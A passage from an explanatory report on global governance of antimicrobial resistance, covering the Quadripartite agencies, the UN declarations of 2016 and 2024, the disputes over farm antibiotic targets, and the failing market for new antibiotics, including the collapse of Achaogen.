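A government can therefore support a limit on farm antibiotics at WHO and oppose it at FAO. Its ministries may never have agreed on a position.

WHO, FAO and WOAH agreed in 2010 to share responsibility for health risks that pass between animals and people. Their arrangement, the Tripartite, had no member responsible for rivers, soil or waste. UNEP joined in March 2022, and the group became the Quadripartite.

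### The joint bodies

WHO hosts a joint secretariat in Geneva that organises the four agencies' shared work. The secretariat combined the results of separate consultations into a single text for the 2026 plan, according to WOAH's *Updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026-2036* (2026). It cannot give the agencies orders. Their main shared fund for country projects is the small AMR trust fund.

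In 2019, a group advising the UN Secretary-General recommended three more bodies. The agencies set up the first, the Global Leaders Group, in November 2020 to press governments to act. The prime ministers of Barbados and Bangladesh were its first chairs. Its members have included ministers, scientists, campaigners and drug company executives, along with the heads of the four agencies. They receive no fee and serve as individuals, so they cannot commit their governments to anything, according to the Global Leaders Group on AMR's *Call for expressions of interest*. That call for new members closed in March 2026. Two months later the secretariat advertised the vacancies again in *Re-advertised* (2026), which suggests it had not found enough suitable candidates.

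The AMR Multi-Stakeholder Partnership Platform followed in 2022. It is a voluntary forum open to governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, and it cannot bind its members. The agencies used it to gather comments on the 2026 plan. ReAct's *From dialogue to progress* (2026), a brief from a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, calls the platform a useful place to meet but says it is still developing.

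Ministers also hold a global conference on AMR about every two years. In 2024 they decided that the previous, current and next hosts would work together between meetings, and that the conferences should hold governments to their commitments. ReAct points out that nobody has yet worked out how the conferences would do this.

Nigeria scheduled the fifth conference for 6 to 8 December 2026. Half of the 1,349 registrants worked in human health, 15.4% in animal health and 5.5% in environmental health, according to the organisers' website, *5th Global Ministerial Conference on Antimicrobial Resistance*. Almost three-quarters were from Nigeria, so these shares may mainly reflect who could attend locally. But they fit a wider pattern in which health ministries lead on AMR while farms use most of the antibiotics.

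The third body recommended in 2019, a scientific panel, took much longer to set up. Part of the difficulty was deciding how much say governments should have over expert advice. WHO and the United States had already clashed over that question in 2017.

### The 2017 guidelines and the Codex code

In November 2017, WHO published guidelines on the use of medically important antimicrobials in food animals. It advised farmers to stop using these drugs to promote growth or to prevent disease in healthy animals, and advised against using the drugs most critical to human medicine even on some sick animals. A note allowed preventive use if a vet saw a high risk that a particular disease would spread and recent laboratory tests guided the choice of drug.

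The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rejected the guidelines the same day. Its acting chief scientist, Chavonda Jacobs-Young, said they were "not supported by sound science", confused disease prevention with growth promotion, and would place unrealistic limits on vets. She also objected to the timing. WHO had asked for new international standards through the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which FAO and WHO founded and where governments negotiate food standards, but had then published its own advice just before the Codex task force on AMR first met. The National Pork Producers Council, which represents American pig farmers, said that withholding necessary antibiotics would be unethical and would make animals suffer.

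The criticism of the science was partly fair. WHO rated the evidence for its main recommendations as low quality but still called them strong. However, its rating system starts all evidence from non-randomised studies at a low grade, and few researchers run randomised trials on national farm policy. Karen Tang and colleagues, who reviewed 181 studies for WHO, found that resistance in animals was typically 10 to 15 percentage points lower where farms had restricted antibiotics. Only 21 of the studies measured resistance in people.

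The claim that WHO had confused prevention with growth promotion was weaker, because the guidelines covered them in separate recommendations. The actual disagreement was over preventive use, which American vets could still authorise for a whole herd.

Codex took four more years to revise its code of practice on foodborne resistance. The United States led the group that drafted the new text, and the commission adopted it in November 2021.

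| Use of medically important drugs | WHO guidelines, 2017 | US rules since 2017 | Codex code, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | Advised against | Illegal | Not responsible use |
| Preventing disease in healthy animals | Advised against, with a narrow exception | Allowed if a vet authorises it | Only in well-defined, exceptional circumstances, with professional oversight |
| Controlling disease after some animals fall ill | Acceptable, except with critically important drugs | Allowed | Acceptable with professional oversight |
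| Treating a sick animal | Acceptable, except with the highest-priority drugs | Allowed | Acceptable |

The code moved close to WHO's position on growth promotion. It also accepts growth promoters that are not used in human medicine, provided that a government has first assessed the risk to people. Its wording on prevention is stricter than the USDA's reaction in 2017 suggested it would be. Feeding tylosin to feedlot cattle for 100 days is hard to describe as exceptional. But under the code, vets should also follow the product label and national law, so a government that permits routine use can argue that it complies, and Codex has no inspectors who could decide otherwise.

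The 2026 plan calls for WOAH to develop a veterinary version of WHO's AWaRe groups, which is likely to cause a similar argument. WHO ranks drugs by their value to human patients, while WOAH's own list, kept since 2007, ranks them by their value to animals. Fluoroquinolones and macrolides are in the top category of both lists, so anyone combining the two would have to decide whether human or animal needs come first. Health Policy Watch reported that farm businesses and vets already resist stricter guidance from WOAH.

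### Powers and their limits

The four agencies can write standards, collect data and advise governments. They cannot enter a farm without permission or fine anyone, and WOAH needs a government's consent even to publish that country's figures. The agencies also lack the money to build laboratories or water systems on the scale that poorer countries need.

Trade law gives Codex standards some extra force. Under World Trade Organization rules, a food safety measure that conforms to Codex is presumed lawful, while a country with a stricter measure must justify it scientifically. This encourages countries with weak rules to strengthen them, but it can also help exporters challenge strict rules. The EU bans meat from animals raised with any antimicrobial growth promoter, but the Codex code accepts some of these drugs and so gives the ban little support.

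The EU can close a large market to exporters, which the four agencies cannot do. Brazil fixed a gap in its supervision of poultry feed while European auditors were still in the country. An FAO adviser could have found the same gap, but Brazil would not have lost sales if it had left the gap unfixed.

### The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action

In 2024, UN members invited the four agencies to establish the Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against AMR in 2025. The panel would assess existing research, identify gaps and set out policy options for governments. The agencies planned to launch it at a UN environment meeting in Nairobi on 10 December 2025, but by then the event was meant only to "advance discussions", according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Science to inform Transformative Policies*.

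One cause of delay was legal. *Why the IPEA Matters Now* (2026), a joint brief by the non-profit antibiotic developer GARDP and several research and campaign groups, explains that the UN's invitation did not settle who had the authority to create the panel. The agencies had to find a way to create it that satisfied the rules of all four.

Governments and scientists also disagreed about who should control the IPEA. Under the first draft of its founding document, a plenary of governments and experts would elect the six scientists leading the work. ESCMID's *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document*, from Europe's main society for clinical microbiology, objected that this resembled the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the UN had asked for an independent body.

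The November 2025 draft removed the plenary and put 30 experts in charge, with governments as observers. This satisfied one objection, but *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025), published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warned that the four agencies would have too much influence. The agencies would provide the secretariat, hosted by UNEP, and sit on the expert committee. The secretariat would also choose the first experts.

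South Centre was also concerned that the draft guaranteed no funding, not even for experts' travel. Experts from poorer countries might therefore miss the only in-person meeting each year, where members would probably settle the most important questions. The committee could decide without them because only a simple majority of members had to be present.

*Designing an AMR Scientific Panel* (Amuasi, 2025) places the IPCC at one end of a range of possible designs. The IPCC's member governments approve the summary of each major report line by line, which is slow and exposes the text to political pressure, but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The One Health High-Level Expert Panel is at the other end. Its scientists serve two-year terms and advise the four agencies directly. The November draft is closer to the expert panel's design.

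The 2017 dispute shows the drawback of each design. WHO's experts wrote strict advice without negotiating it, and the USDA dismissed it within a day. Codex negotiated with governments for four years and produced a softer text that they adopted. An expert-led panel on AMR risks having its advice dismissed as WHO's was, especially if it takes up preventive use of antimicrobials on farms.

The comparison with the IPCC is also limited because governments use the IPCC's reports in negotiations under climate treaties, which oblige them to report their emissions. The AMR panel would advise governments that have no comparable treaty on AMR. *What the Independent Panel for Evidence for Action Against AMR Can Learn*, a Center for Global Development working paper comparing earlier health panels, concluded that a panel's success may depend less on its structure than on how it positions itself.

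In November 2026 the agencies still intended to establish the panel before the end of the year, according to *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026) by Global Strategy Lab, a Canadian research group. They had prepared its terms of reference, a conflict of interest policy and rules for choosing members and topics, but the panel had not begun any assessments. Global Strategy Lab was asking AMR experts which subjects the panel should cover in its first two years. GARDP and its co-signatories want a global assessment every two years, timed for the ministerial conferences, with shorter notes whenever governments need a quick answer.

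### Budget cuts and the case for the Quadripartite

The panel will start at a bad time for its founders. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reported in October that the UN institutions responsible for AMR faced budget cuts and questions about leadership. WHO's members had already approved a 2026–2027 budget about a fifth smaller than WHO first proposed. The heads of both WHO and FAO are due to leave office in 2027, so the panel may spend its first year without knowing how much their successors care about it.

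ReAct's main criticism is that the system is fragmented, with unclear mandates and little explanation of how the bodies relate to each other. The Global Leaders Group, the partnership platform and the ministerial conferences all review progress or encourage governments to act, and none can do much when a government fails to act. Every joint decision also has to suit four organisations with different members and rules, which partly explains why the panel missed its first deadline by about a year.

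The strongest argument for the Quadripartite is that its members would otherwise do the same work separately. Governments now follow one global plan and complete one annual survey, when the four agencies might each have issued their own. The survey also gives health, farming and environment officials a reason to meet, which in some countries they might not otherwise do. ReAct itself credits the ministerial conferences with steady progress and notes that participation has nearly tripled since the first one in 2014. This coordination costs little compared with the programmes governments would need to carry out the plan.

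Merging the four agencies' work on AMR into one body would remove some duplication, but that body would still depend on the same ministries for data and money. ReAct suggests that governments instead consider whether they can meet the targets they set in 2024 through voluntary arrangements or need a binding agreement. Such an agreement could give the agencies powers they now lack, but the governments that objected to WHO's advice in 2017 would have to consent to it.

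## The United Nations declarations of 2016 and 2024

World leaders have met twice at the UN General Assembly to discuss AMR, in September 2016 and September 2024. Each time they agreed on a political declaration, which states what governments intend to do but is not legally binding. The 2016 declaration has no numerical targets. The 2024 declaration has several, but during negotiations governments removed a proposed target to cut antimicrobial use in farming by 30%.

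### The two texts compared

According to WHO, AMR was only the fourth health issue the General Assembly had taken up, after HIV, noncommunicable diseases and Ebola. The table compares the General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2016) with its *Political declaration of the high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance* (2024).

| | 2016 | 2024 |
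|---|---|---|
| Targets | None with a number | By 2030, 10% fewer deaths associated with bacterial resistance, and at least 70% of human antibiotic use from the Access group |
| Money | "Adequate, predictable and sustained" funding, with no amount | $100 million to help at least 60% of countries have funded plans by 2030 |
| Animal use | More appropriate use, with no mention of growth promotion | A "meaningful" reduction by 2030, and a need to phase out medically important growth promoters, with no date |
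| Evidence | Better surveillance, and a temporary group to advise on coordination | An independent panel in 2025, and 80% of countries able to test for resistance in all the microbes WHO monitors by 2030 |
| Follow-up | One report to the General Assembly by 2019 | A progress report in 2026–27, reviews every two years and another meeting in 2029 |

The 2016 declaration had its clearest effect on institutions. It created a coordination group that later recommended the Global Leaders Group, the partnership platform and the scientific panel. The declaration also committed governments to write national plans. Almost every country now has one, but WHO had already asked for them in its 2015 plan, so the declaration is only partly responsible.

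Other parts of the 2016 declaration produced no results. Governments asked WHO to finish a global framework for developing, distributing and preserving antimicrobials, which might have become a common set of rules. They never adopted the framework, and the 2024 declaration does not mention it. *Catalyzing Policy Action to Address AMR* (2024), a South Centre research paper, criticised the weak follow-through on commitments and funding. Because the commitments lacked amounts or deadlines, it was hard to show that any particular government had failed to meet them.

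In 2016, governments agreed to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". Ten years later, a dispute over almost the same words delayed WHO's global plan. The 2024 declaration refers to "relevant multilateral agreements" instead, so Brazil and its allies were resisting the return of wording that governments had recently left out.

### The target for deaths

The main target in the 2024 declaration is to cut annual deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 to about 4.46 million. The target is not adjusted for population growth. The UN expects the world to have about 10% more people in 2030 than in 2019, so the death rate would have to fall by about 18%.

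The estimate for 2021 is 4.71 million, so on paper the world had achieved nearly half the cut in two of the eleven years. The declaration cannot have caused this fall, because governments agreed on it three years later. There are also good reasons not to treat the fall as progress.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, lockdowns, masks and school closures slowed the spread of many other infections, including some that cause bacterial pneumonia. Several returned when the restrictions ended. COVID-19 also killed many old and frail people who might otherwise have died of a resistant infection in the same years. Resistance got worse in some places. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that resistant infections starting in American hospitals and deaths from them both rose by at least 15% in 2020.

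The estimates are also too uncertain to measure such a small change reliably. The 95% interval for 2021 includes both the 2019 baseline and the 2030 target. The change between two years may be known more precisely than either total, because the same models produce both totals and may err in the same direction. But THISDAYLIVE's *Africa Seeks Increased Funding to Combat Drug-resistant Infections* (2026) reports that officials preparing for the Abuja conference in December 2026 were still using the 2021 figure, so they could not tell whether deaths had risen since the pandemic.

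Governments could meet this target without using fewer antibiotics. The declaration cites an estimate that vaccination, clean water and better infection control could prevent more than 750,000 deaths a year from resistance in low- and middle-income countries, about one and a half times the required cut. Meeting the target this way would not show that doctors or farmers had limited their use of antibiotics. The target is also global, and the declaration assigns no share of it to any country.

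### From the first draft to the final text

Malta and Barbados led the negotiations, according to IISD's *Countries Commit to Increased Action on Antimicrobial Resistance*. They began with the United Nations' *Political Declaration of the High-level Meeting on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2024), a draft dated 20 May 2024. Leaders approved the final version on 26 September, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 7 October.

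| | First draft, May 2024 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10% fewer deaths "caused by" resistance | 10% fewer deaths "associated with" resistance |
| Access antibiotics | At least 80% of human use | At least 70% of human use |
| Total farm use | At least 30% lower by 2030 | "Strive to meaningfully reduce" by 2030 |
| Medically important drugs given to animals for non-medical purposes | End by 2030 | A need to phase out growth promotion, with no date |
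| Routine preventive use in healthy animals | A need to phase it out for medically important drugs | "Prudent and responsible" preventive use |
| National plans | Dedicated money in the national budgets of 60% of countries | "Funded plans" in 60% of countries |
| Scientific panel | Monitors trends and gives governments regular guidance | Helps governments generate and use evidence, with existing resources |

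The change in the death target did not weaken it. Deaths "caused by" resistance would most naturally mean attributable deaths, which the draft put at 1.27 million. A 10% cut would have left 1.14 million, the same as the estimate for 2021 that researchers published ten days before the leaders met. The draft target would have seemed already met, although the same study also lowered its estimate for 2019. People still confuse attributable deaths with associated deaths, which the adopted target uses. For example, ReAct's *Abuja meeting postponed* (2026) describes that target as a cut in attributable deaths.

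The final goal for Access antibiotics, 70%, is still higher than WHO's earlier goal of 60% in each country by 2023. But the 70% applies to the world as a whole, "taking into account national contexts", so no single country has to reach it. Neither declaration limits total human use of antibiotics, which is defensible while so many patients go without them.

Under the draft, a country would have counted toward the funding goal only if its own budget had dedicated money for its plan, which 11% of countries then had. The adopted text dropped this definition, so money from any source counts. Governments added the $100 million at the same time. If about a tenth of countries already had funded plans, the $100 million comes to about $1 million for each additional country needed to reach 60%. The declaration calls this money catalytic, meaning that it should attract larger sums. It also estimates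 that treating resistant infections could cost $412 billion a year.

The change to the panel helps explain its slow start. Governments asked the four agencies to consult every member state on the panel's membership and duties before creating it, and told them to use existing resources. Governments also dropped a commitment to national laws and plans against antimicrobial pollution. South Centre's *Leveraging the Antimicrobial Resistance Declarations of 2024 to Reduce the Burden* (2025) judged that the commitments fell short on money, overuse and the environment.

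Some of the draft's targets stayed unchanged, including one for laboratory testing and one for 95% of countries to answer the annual TrACSS survey. Governments had nearly met the survey target by 2026, though it requires less of them than any other target.

### Who opposed the farm targets

The 30% cut was less sudden than its opponents suggested. At a ministerial conference in Muscat, Oman, in 2022, 47 countries, not including the United States, had endorsed a manifesto calling for a cut of 30% to 50% in farm use by 2030.

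*US pressure weakens global commitments on antimicrobial resistance*, an article by the American investigative group US Right to Know, describes a private UN document of 6 June 2024 that lists governments' objections to the draft. The United States proposed deleting the farm targets, as did Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which negotiated as a group. People close to the talks said that HealthforAnimals, which represents veterinary drug makers, and the International Poultry Council had also objected. By 9 September the draft no longer included numerical farm targets. ReAct had found that the July version reflected its concerns, but called the next version "very watered down".

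The US Department of Health and Human Services argued that an arbitrary target would take no account of drugs that animals need, and that governments first had to know which drugs farmers used and why. The United States did not collect such data itself. Javier Yugueros-Marcos, who led WOAH's work on AMR, replied that data supported the targets and that the world as a whole could achieve them.

The objection about data is partly right, since few governments let WOAH publish their figures and nobody knows the world's "current level" precisely. But a government can measure a fall in total use without knowing the purpose of every dose. The EU tracks progress toward its own goal with sales figures, and the United States publishes sales figures every year.

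The cut would still have been difficult. Acosta and colleagues' projection implies that farm use will grow by about 1.2% a year if practice stays the same, because there will be more animals. To cut total use by 30% in six years, farmers would have had to cut use per kilogram of animal by about 35%. The Netherlands achieved more than that in six years, but it had records from every farm and government pressure, both of which most countries lack.

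In May 2024, a group led by the South African doctor Marc Mendelson had proposed in *The Lancet* a 30% cut that applied only to inappropriate use in animals. This proposal answers the objection about sick animals but is harder to measure, because someone has to judge which treatments were appropriate.

The American government said it supported ending the use of medically important drugs for growth promotion, a use already closed to its own farmers, but the final text has no deadline for this. The Animal Health Institute, which represents American veterinary drug companies, had expressed concerns in an internal email about the wording on growth promotion as well as on volumes.

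American pig farmers celebrated the outcome. In a statement carried in Independent Ag Network's *U.S. Pork Producers, Veterinarians Protected from Misguided Antimicrobial Reduction Mandate* (2024), the National Pork Producers Council claimed that without its efforts the UN could have implemented a 30% cut by 2030. The declaration is not binding, so the UN could not have imposed one. But campaigners and importing countries could have used an agreed number to demand stricter rules, and the industry may have feared that they would.

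Other bodies may restore some of the lost wording. In July 2025 FAO's members endorsed a resolution on antimicrobial use in farming. Muñoz-Tellez (2025), who coordinates the South Centre's health programme, described it as part of a collective effort to stop overuse, including routine doses for healthy animals. She added that there was still no comprehensive way to hold governments to account.

### Why there is no treaty

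Some governments formally called for a binding treaty on AMR at a ministerial conference in 2019, according to ReAct, but negotiations have never begun.

The best-developed proposals follow the Paris Agreement on climate change. Susan Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues set one out in 2020. Under their proposal, governments would first agree on a global goal. Each would then decide on its own contribution and report on it regularly. Independent scientists would assess the combined progress, and governments would replace their contributions with more ambitious ones. Some duties would apply to every country, while others would depend on each country's circumstances.

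AMR governance has a goal for reducing deaths, an annual survey and a plan for a scientific panel. But nobody checks whether the national plans together would achieve the goal, and no government has a legal duty to report.

The comparison with climate change is limited because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, whereas a course of antibiotics may be wasted in one country and save a life in another. National limits on antibiotics would therefore have to reflect need, which researchers can estimate only roughly. The Paris Agreement also doesn't oblige countries to meet the targets they set, so a similar agreement on antibiotics would bind countries to follow procedures more than to restrain their use.

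ReAct suggests that governments could adopt the cycle of reporting and review used for climate change without waiting for a treaty. It points to tuberculosis, where ministers called for a system of accountability in 2017 and two later UN meetings strengthened it. Between 2018 and 2022 countries treated about 34 million people, against a target of 40 million, but even with regular review, funding in 2022 was less than half of the $13 billion a year that governments had promised to raise. Most national AMR plans also lack funding.

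Supporters of a treaty saw another chance when governments began negotiating a binding WHO Pandemic Agreement in 2021. Bacterial infections often complicate viral ones, and doctors had given COVID-19 patients many unnecessary antibiotics. An early draft would have required countries to carry out national action plans on AMR. The agreement that governments adopted in May 2025 sets no limit on antibiotic use and no target for resistance.

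The agreement was in any case an awkward fit for such rules, because much of it concerns how countries share samples, vaccines and drugs in an emergency, while resistance builds up over decades. AMR provisions would also have had to wait for the annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, which negotiators were still trying to finish in April 2026, according to Duru (2026), in *Seal pandemic deal before Geneva talks*.

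A binding treaty would provide the shared limits and aid that its supporters want, and it would outlast changes of government. But in 2022 Steven Hoffman, a long-standing advocate of an AMR treaty, and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Trade and financial agreements were the main exception. In other fields, enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to improve results. An AMR treaty would therefore need penalties, which would make governments more reluctant to join.

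Governments that rejected a voluntary 30% goal in the 2024 negotiations are unlikely to ratify a binding one. But a treaty would not need every government, because it binds only the countries that join. The UN, by contrast, adopted its declaration by consensus, which gave each objecting government great influence over the text. The 47 supporters of the Muscat Manifesto could in principle have agreed on stricter rules among themselves, though they might have had to restrict imports, as the EU does, to protect their farmers.

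### The ministerial conferences and the Abuja Compact

Between UN meetings, ministers review progress at conferences that any government can offer to host.

| Year | Host | Main result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Netherlands | Support for WHO's first global plan | Outcome statement |
| 2019 | Netherlands | Launch of the AMR trust fund | In operation |
| 2022 | Oman | Muscat Manifesto, with the first global targets for human and animal use | Endorsed by 47 countries |
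| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | Jeddah Commitments | Adopted |
| 2026 | Nigeria | Abuja Compact | Draft on 5 December 2026 |

The *Jeddah Commitments* (2024), from the Fourth Global High-Level Ministerial Conference on AMR, came seven weeks after the UN declaration. According to ReAct, ministers encouraged the conference's previous, current and next hosts to bring together the World Bank, other development banks and private donors, and called for a long-term plan to finance the response. Large aid cuts followed within months.

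Nigeria was to host the next conference from 28 to 30 June 2026 but postponed it until 6 to 8 December. The Federal Government of Nigeria's *Postponement Of The 5th Global High-level Ministerial Conference On Antimicrobial Resistance (AMR)* mentioned only consultations with partners, and ReAct complained that the circumstances remained unclear.

The delay gave governments time to change the main document. In June it was called the Abuja Accord and would have set up a way to track whether governments kept the promises they had made at successive conferences and UN meetings, but ReAct found nothing in it about money. By October it had become the Abuja Compact, and Fletcher reported that the new draft asked governments to include AMR in their routine budgets. It also asked them to recommit to the 2024 goals, report more data on resistance and drug use, and invest in prevention, research and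 regional manufacturing.

None of this text had been agreed. The 5th Global High-Level Ministerial Conference on AMR invited comments on what it called a working document, and on 5 December the Compact was still "proposed", according to *What to expect as Nigeria hosts Africa's first global ministerial conference* (Adebowale-Tambe, 2026). The organisers listed participants from 69 countries, just over a third of the UN's membership, and none from Brazil, one of the largest users of antibiotics in livestock.

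Governments have kept some of their 2024 promises, such as updating the global plan, but the scientific panel missed its deadline and the AMR trust fund is far short of its $100 million target. The share of countries able to test for all the microbes WHO monitors is less than half the target for 2030. The next high-level meeting is in 2029, which GHTC, a coalition that promotes research on global health, considers too late to correct course if progress is poor.

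An FAO official, Abebe Haile Gabriel, urged each delegation to leave Abuja with at least one financing decision, one policy to change, one innovation to adopt and one partnership with a timetable. Ali Pate, Nigeria's health minister, said the test of the Compact would be national budgets and the number of lives lost. It will be possible to judge the Compact by budgets sooner than by deaths, because the latest global count of deaths is already five years old.

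## The failed market for new antibiotics

When doctors save a new antibiotic for patients whom older drugs cannot help, the drug stays effective for longer, but its maker sells very little of it. Drug companies normally recover their costs through sales, so the restraint that slows resistance also discourages them from developing replacements. Governments have been testing other ways to pay drug companies for about a decade.

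### Why a valuable drug earns so little

A course of antibiotics usually lasts a week or two, while someone with arthritis may take one drug for decades. New antibiotics also compete with cheap generics that still cure most infections. *To Push or To Pull?* (Cama, Leszczynski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of vancomycin, which cost less than £35 a day in Britain when new hepatitis C drugs cost nearly £30,000 per patient. Health services accepted the higher price because the hepatitis C drugs were far better than older treatments. A new antibiotic has such an advantage only when an infection resists all the cheap drugs, which is still rare in rich countries.

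American hospitals have another reason to choose the cheaper drug. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays a hospital one sum for a patient's whole stay, so the hospital bears the extra cost of an expensive antibiotic. Medicare began reforming these rules in 2019, after several new antibiotics had sold poorly.

A reserve antibiotic is useful even when nobody takes it, because surgery and cancer treatment are safer when doctors have a drug for infections that nothing else cures. But a company that charges by the dose earns nothing while the drug goes unused. Cama and colleagues cite estimates that a new antibiotic is worth between $486 million and $12 billion to society, depending on the infection it treats. It is worth between −$4.5 million and $37.4 million to its developer, whereas a new arthritis drug is worth about $1 billion to its developer.

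### Calculating the value to a developer

These private values are net present values (NPVs). An NPV adds up a project's expected income and costs, and gives less weight to money that arrives later:

NPV = Σ *pₜ* (*Rₜ* − *Cₜ*) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *pₜ* is the chance that the project is still going in year *t*, *Rₜ* and *Cₜ* are that year's income and cost, and *r* is the yearly return investors expect. A company that wants to make money should start the project only if the NPV is above zero.

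An infectious disease drug, such as an antibiotic, has a 13.2% chance of reaching the market when it enters its first trial in people, based on success rates that the American biotechnology trade association BIO calculated for 2011 to 2020. The rates were 57.8% in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 38.4% in phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 64.0% in phase 3, which compares it with existing treatment in more patients. Regulators then approved 92.9% of the remaining drugs.

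For the cost of phase 3, the example uses the $96 million that the US government paid the Californian company Achaogen towards late-stage development of its antibiotic plazomicin (Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth, *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin*, 2024). The same paper cites an estimate that a developer needs $350 million over ten years, or $35 million a year, just to keep a new antibiotic on the market. For yearly sales, the example uses the $92.7 million that ceftazidime-avibactam, the leading new drug against carbapenem-resistant gut bacteria, earned in the year to January 2019 (CIDRAP, *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics*, 2019). That leaves $57.7 million a year after upkeep. Approval comes after nine years, as it did for plazomicin. The costs of the first two phases, the dates of the later trials and the 10% return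 are assumptions.

| Step | Years from start | Chance of getting there | Cost or income | Contribution to NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 0 | 100% | −$10 million | −$10.0 million |
| Phase 2 | 2 | 57.8% | −$20 million | −$9.6 million |
| Phase 3 | 5 | 22.2% | −$96 million | −$13.2 million |
| Sales minus upkeep | 10 to 19 | 13.2% | $57.7 million a year | +$19.8 million |
| **Total** | | | | **−$13.0 million** |

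The project loses money even if its drug sells as well as the market leader. It would need sales of about $130 million a year to break even. BioWorld reported in 2019 that all but two of the antibiotics launched in the United States over the previous ten years sold less than $150 million a year. In the same twelve months as ceftazidime-avibactam, a rival drug, meropenem-vaborbactam, earned only $7.9 million, which would cover less than a quarter of the upkeep.

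The example is rough because it is based on a single year of early sales, which may grow, and leaves out the cost of laboratory research, which would make the loss larger. It still helps explain why longer monopolies have helped so little. A 2012 American law gives some new antibiotics five extra years without generic competition, but five more years of the same sales would add less than $5 million to the NPV because the income is so distant and uncertain.

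### Plazomicin and the end of Achaogen

Achaogen started in 2004 and developed plazomicin by modifying an older antibiotic. The company was targeting carbapenem-resistant gut bacteria, which Bloomberg Businessweek reported can kill up to half of the people they infect. Over 15 years the company raised $770 million, some of it for other projects. Investors provided 71%, US government agencies 26% and charities 3%.

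The company ran two late-stage trials. In one, plazomicin worked about as well as standard treatment against complicated urinary infections. The other compared it with colistin in patients with severe carbapenem-resistant infections, for which doctors most needed a new drug. Fewer of the patients on plazomicin died or had serious complications, but Achaogen could not find enough patients to prove the difference. In June 2018 the FDA therefore approved plazomicin only for complicated urinary infections in adults with few or no other options. It also required further work, including trials in children and five years of monitoring for resistance. An Achaogen executive later estimated that such obligations cost $35 million.

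Plazomicin went on sale in July 2018 at just under $5,000 per course. Before the company went public in 2014, an expert panel had discussed $15,000 as a possible price for drugs of this kind. Even at the lower price, plazomicin cost $945 a day, compared with $56 for colistin. Hospitals take months to add a new drug to their lists, and laboratories had no automated test for whether plazomicin would work. Drugs of its class can also damage the kidneys and hearing. One financial analyst had forecast U.S. sales of $63 million a year, but sales for the rest of 2018 came to $0.8 million, or about 160 courses at the launch price.

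Meanwhile, Achaogen was paying for a sales force, manufacturing and research on other drugs. It lost $186 million in 2018, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019). Its cash fell from $145 million to $31 million during the year, and in December its bank blocked access to $25 million as security for a loan. Achaogen raised another $13.6 million in February 2019, enough for about one more quarter, and went bankrupt on 15 April.

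Achaogen's assets sold for $16 million at auction. The Indian company Cipla paid $4.65 million for the rights to plazomicin outside China, and a Chinese company paid $4.5 million for the rights within China. Neither has made the drug widely available. WHO placed plazomicin in its Reserve group the year Achaogen collapsed.

ReAct has reported that some experts think the market worked as it should, because Achaogen had not shown that plazomicin was better than the alternatives. That explains part of the failure, since two rival drugs sold more. But the whole American market for new drugs against these bacteria was worth an estimated $289 million a year, so plazomicin would have needed about an eighth of it just to cover upkeep. The rarity of the infections probably also explains why Achaogen could not find enough patients for its trial against colistin. A country that controls resistance well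 therefore makes new antibiotics harder to test and sell.

### The retreat of large companies

In other fields, a large company often buys a promising drug from a small one and pays for the launch. Achaogen had little hope of this because AstraZeneca had sold its antibiotics business in 2016, and Sanofi and Novartis had given up antibiotic research in 2018. After Achaogen went bankrupt, investors became reluctant to fund similar companies. Melinta, which sold four antibiotics, went bankrupt later in 2019.

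Merck stayed longer, but in 2026 it decided to stop selling its antibiotic Recarbrio in the United States, seven years after approval, according to CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*. Experts again disagreed about the reason. Brad Spellberg, a hospital medical chief in Los Angeles, said that Recarbrio was not meaningfully different from its rivals and "was never going to be used". Henry Skinner, who runs an investment fund for antibiotics, was more worried, because Merck had done the costly trials needed to give the drug to small children, while smaller companies had completed only 10% of the children's studies that regulators required of them. Both views can be right, since patients may hardly miss Recarbrio but still lose out if no large company will run such trials.

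The number of drugs in development has also fallen. WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) lists 90 antibacterial products in human trials as of February 2025, down from 97 in 2023. Between the two counts, regulators approved four products and developers withdrew ten, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*.

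| WHO's 2025 review | Number |
|---|---|
| Products in human trials | 90 |
| Traditional antibiotics among them | 50 |
| Products that WHO considers innovative | 15 |
| Products effective against at least one "critical" bacterium | 5 |
| New drugs authorised since July 2017 | 17 |
| Authorised drugs from a new chemical class | 2 |

The count of 15 innovative products may be too high, because WHO lacked the data to rule out cross-resistance for ten of them. Cross-resistance means that bacteria that resist an existing drug also resist the new one. If each of the 15 had the 13.2% chance used in the example, about two would reach patients, though products already in later trials have a better chance.

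Since WHO's cut-off, the FDA has approved two antibiotics that work in new ways, gepotidacin in March 2025 and zoliflodacin in December 2025. Both treat gonorrhoea, and neither solves resistant infections in intensive care. Earlier-stage research remains active, with 232 projects at 148 companies and institutes, but 90% of the companies have fewer than 50 employees. Few of them could finance a drug launch, since Achaogen could not do so with $770 million.

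### Push funding

Push funding pays part of the cost of developing a drug, whether or not the drug succeeds. The best-known funder is CARB-X, a partnership at Boston University that began in 2016 with money from the US government and the British charity Wellcome. It supports laboratory work and the first human trials. By 2025 it had backed more than 100 projects, of which about 20 had reached human trials. The only products it had backed that were on the market were diagnostic tests, but many of the drugs had not had time to finish development.

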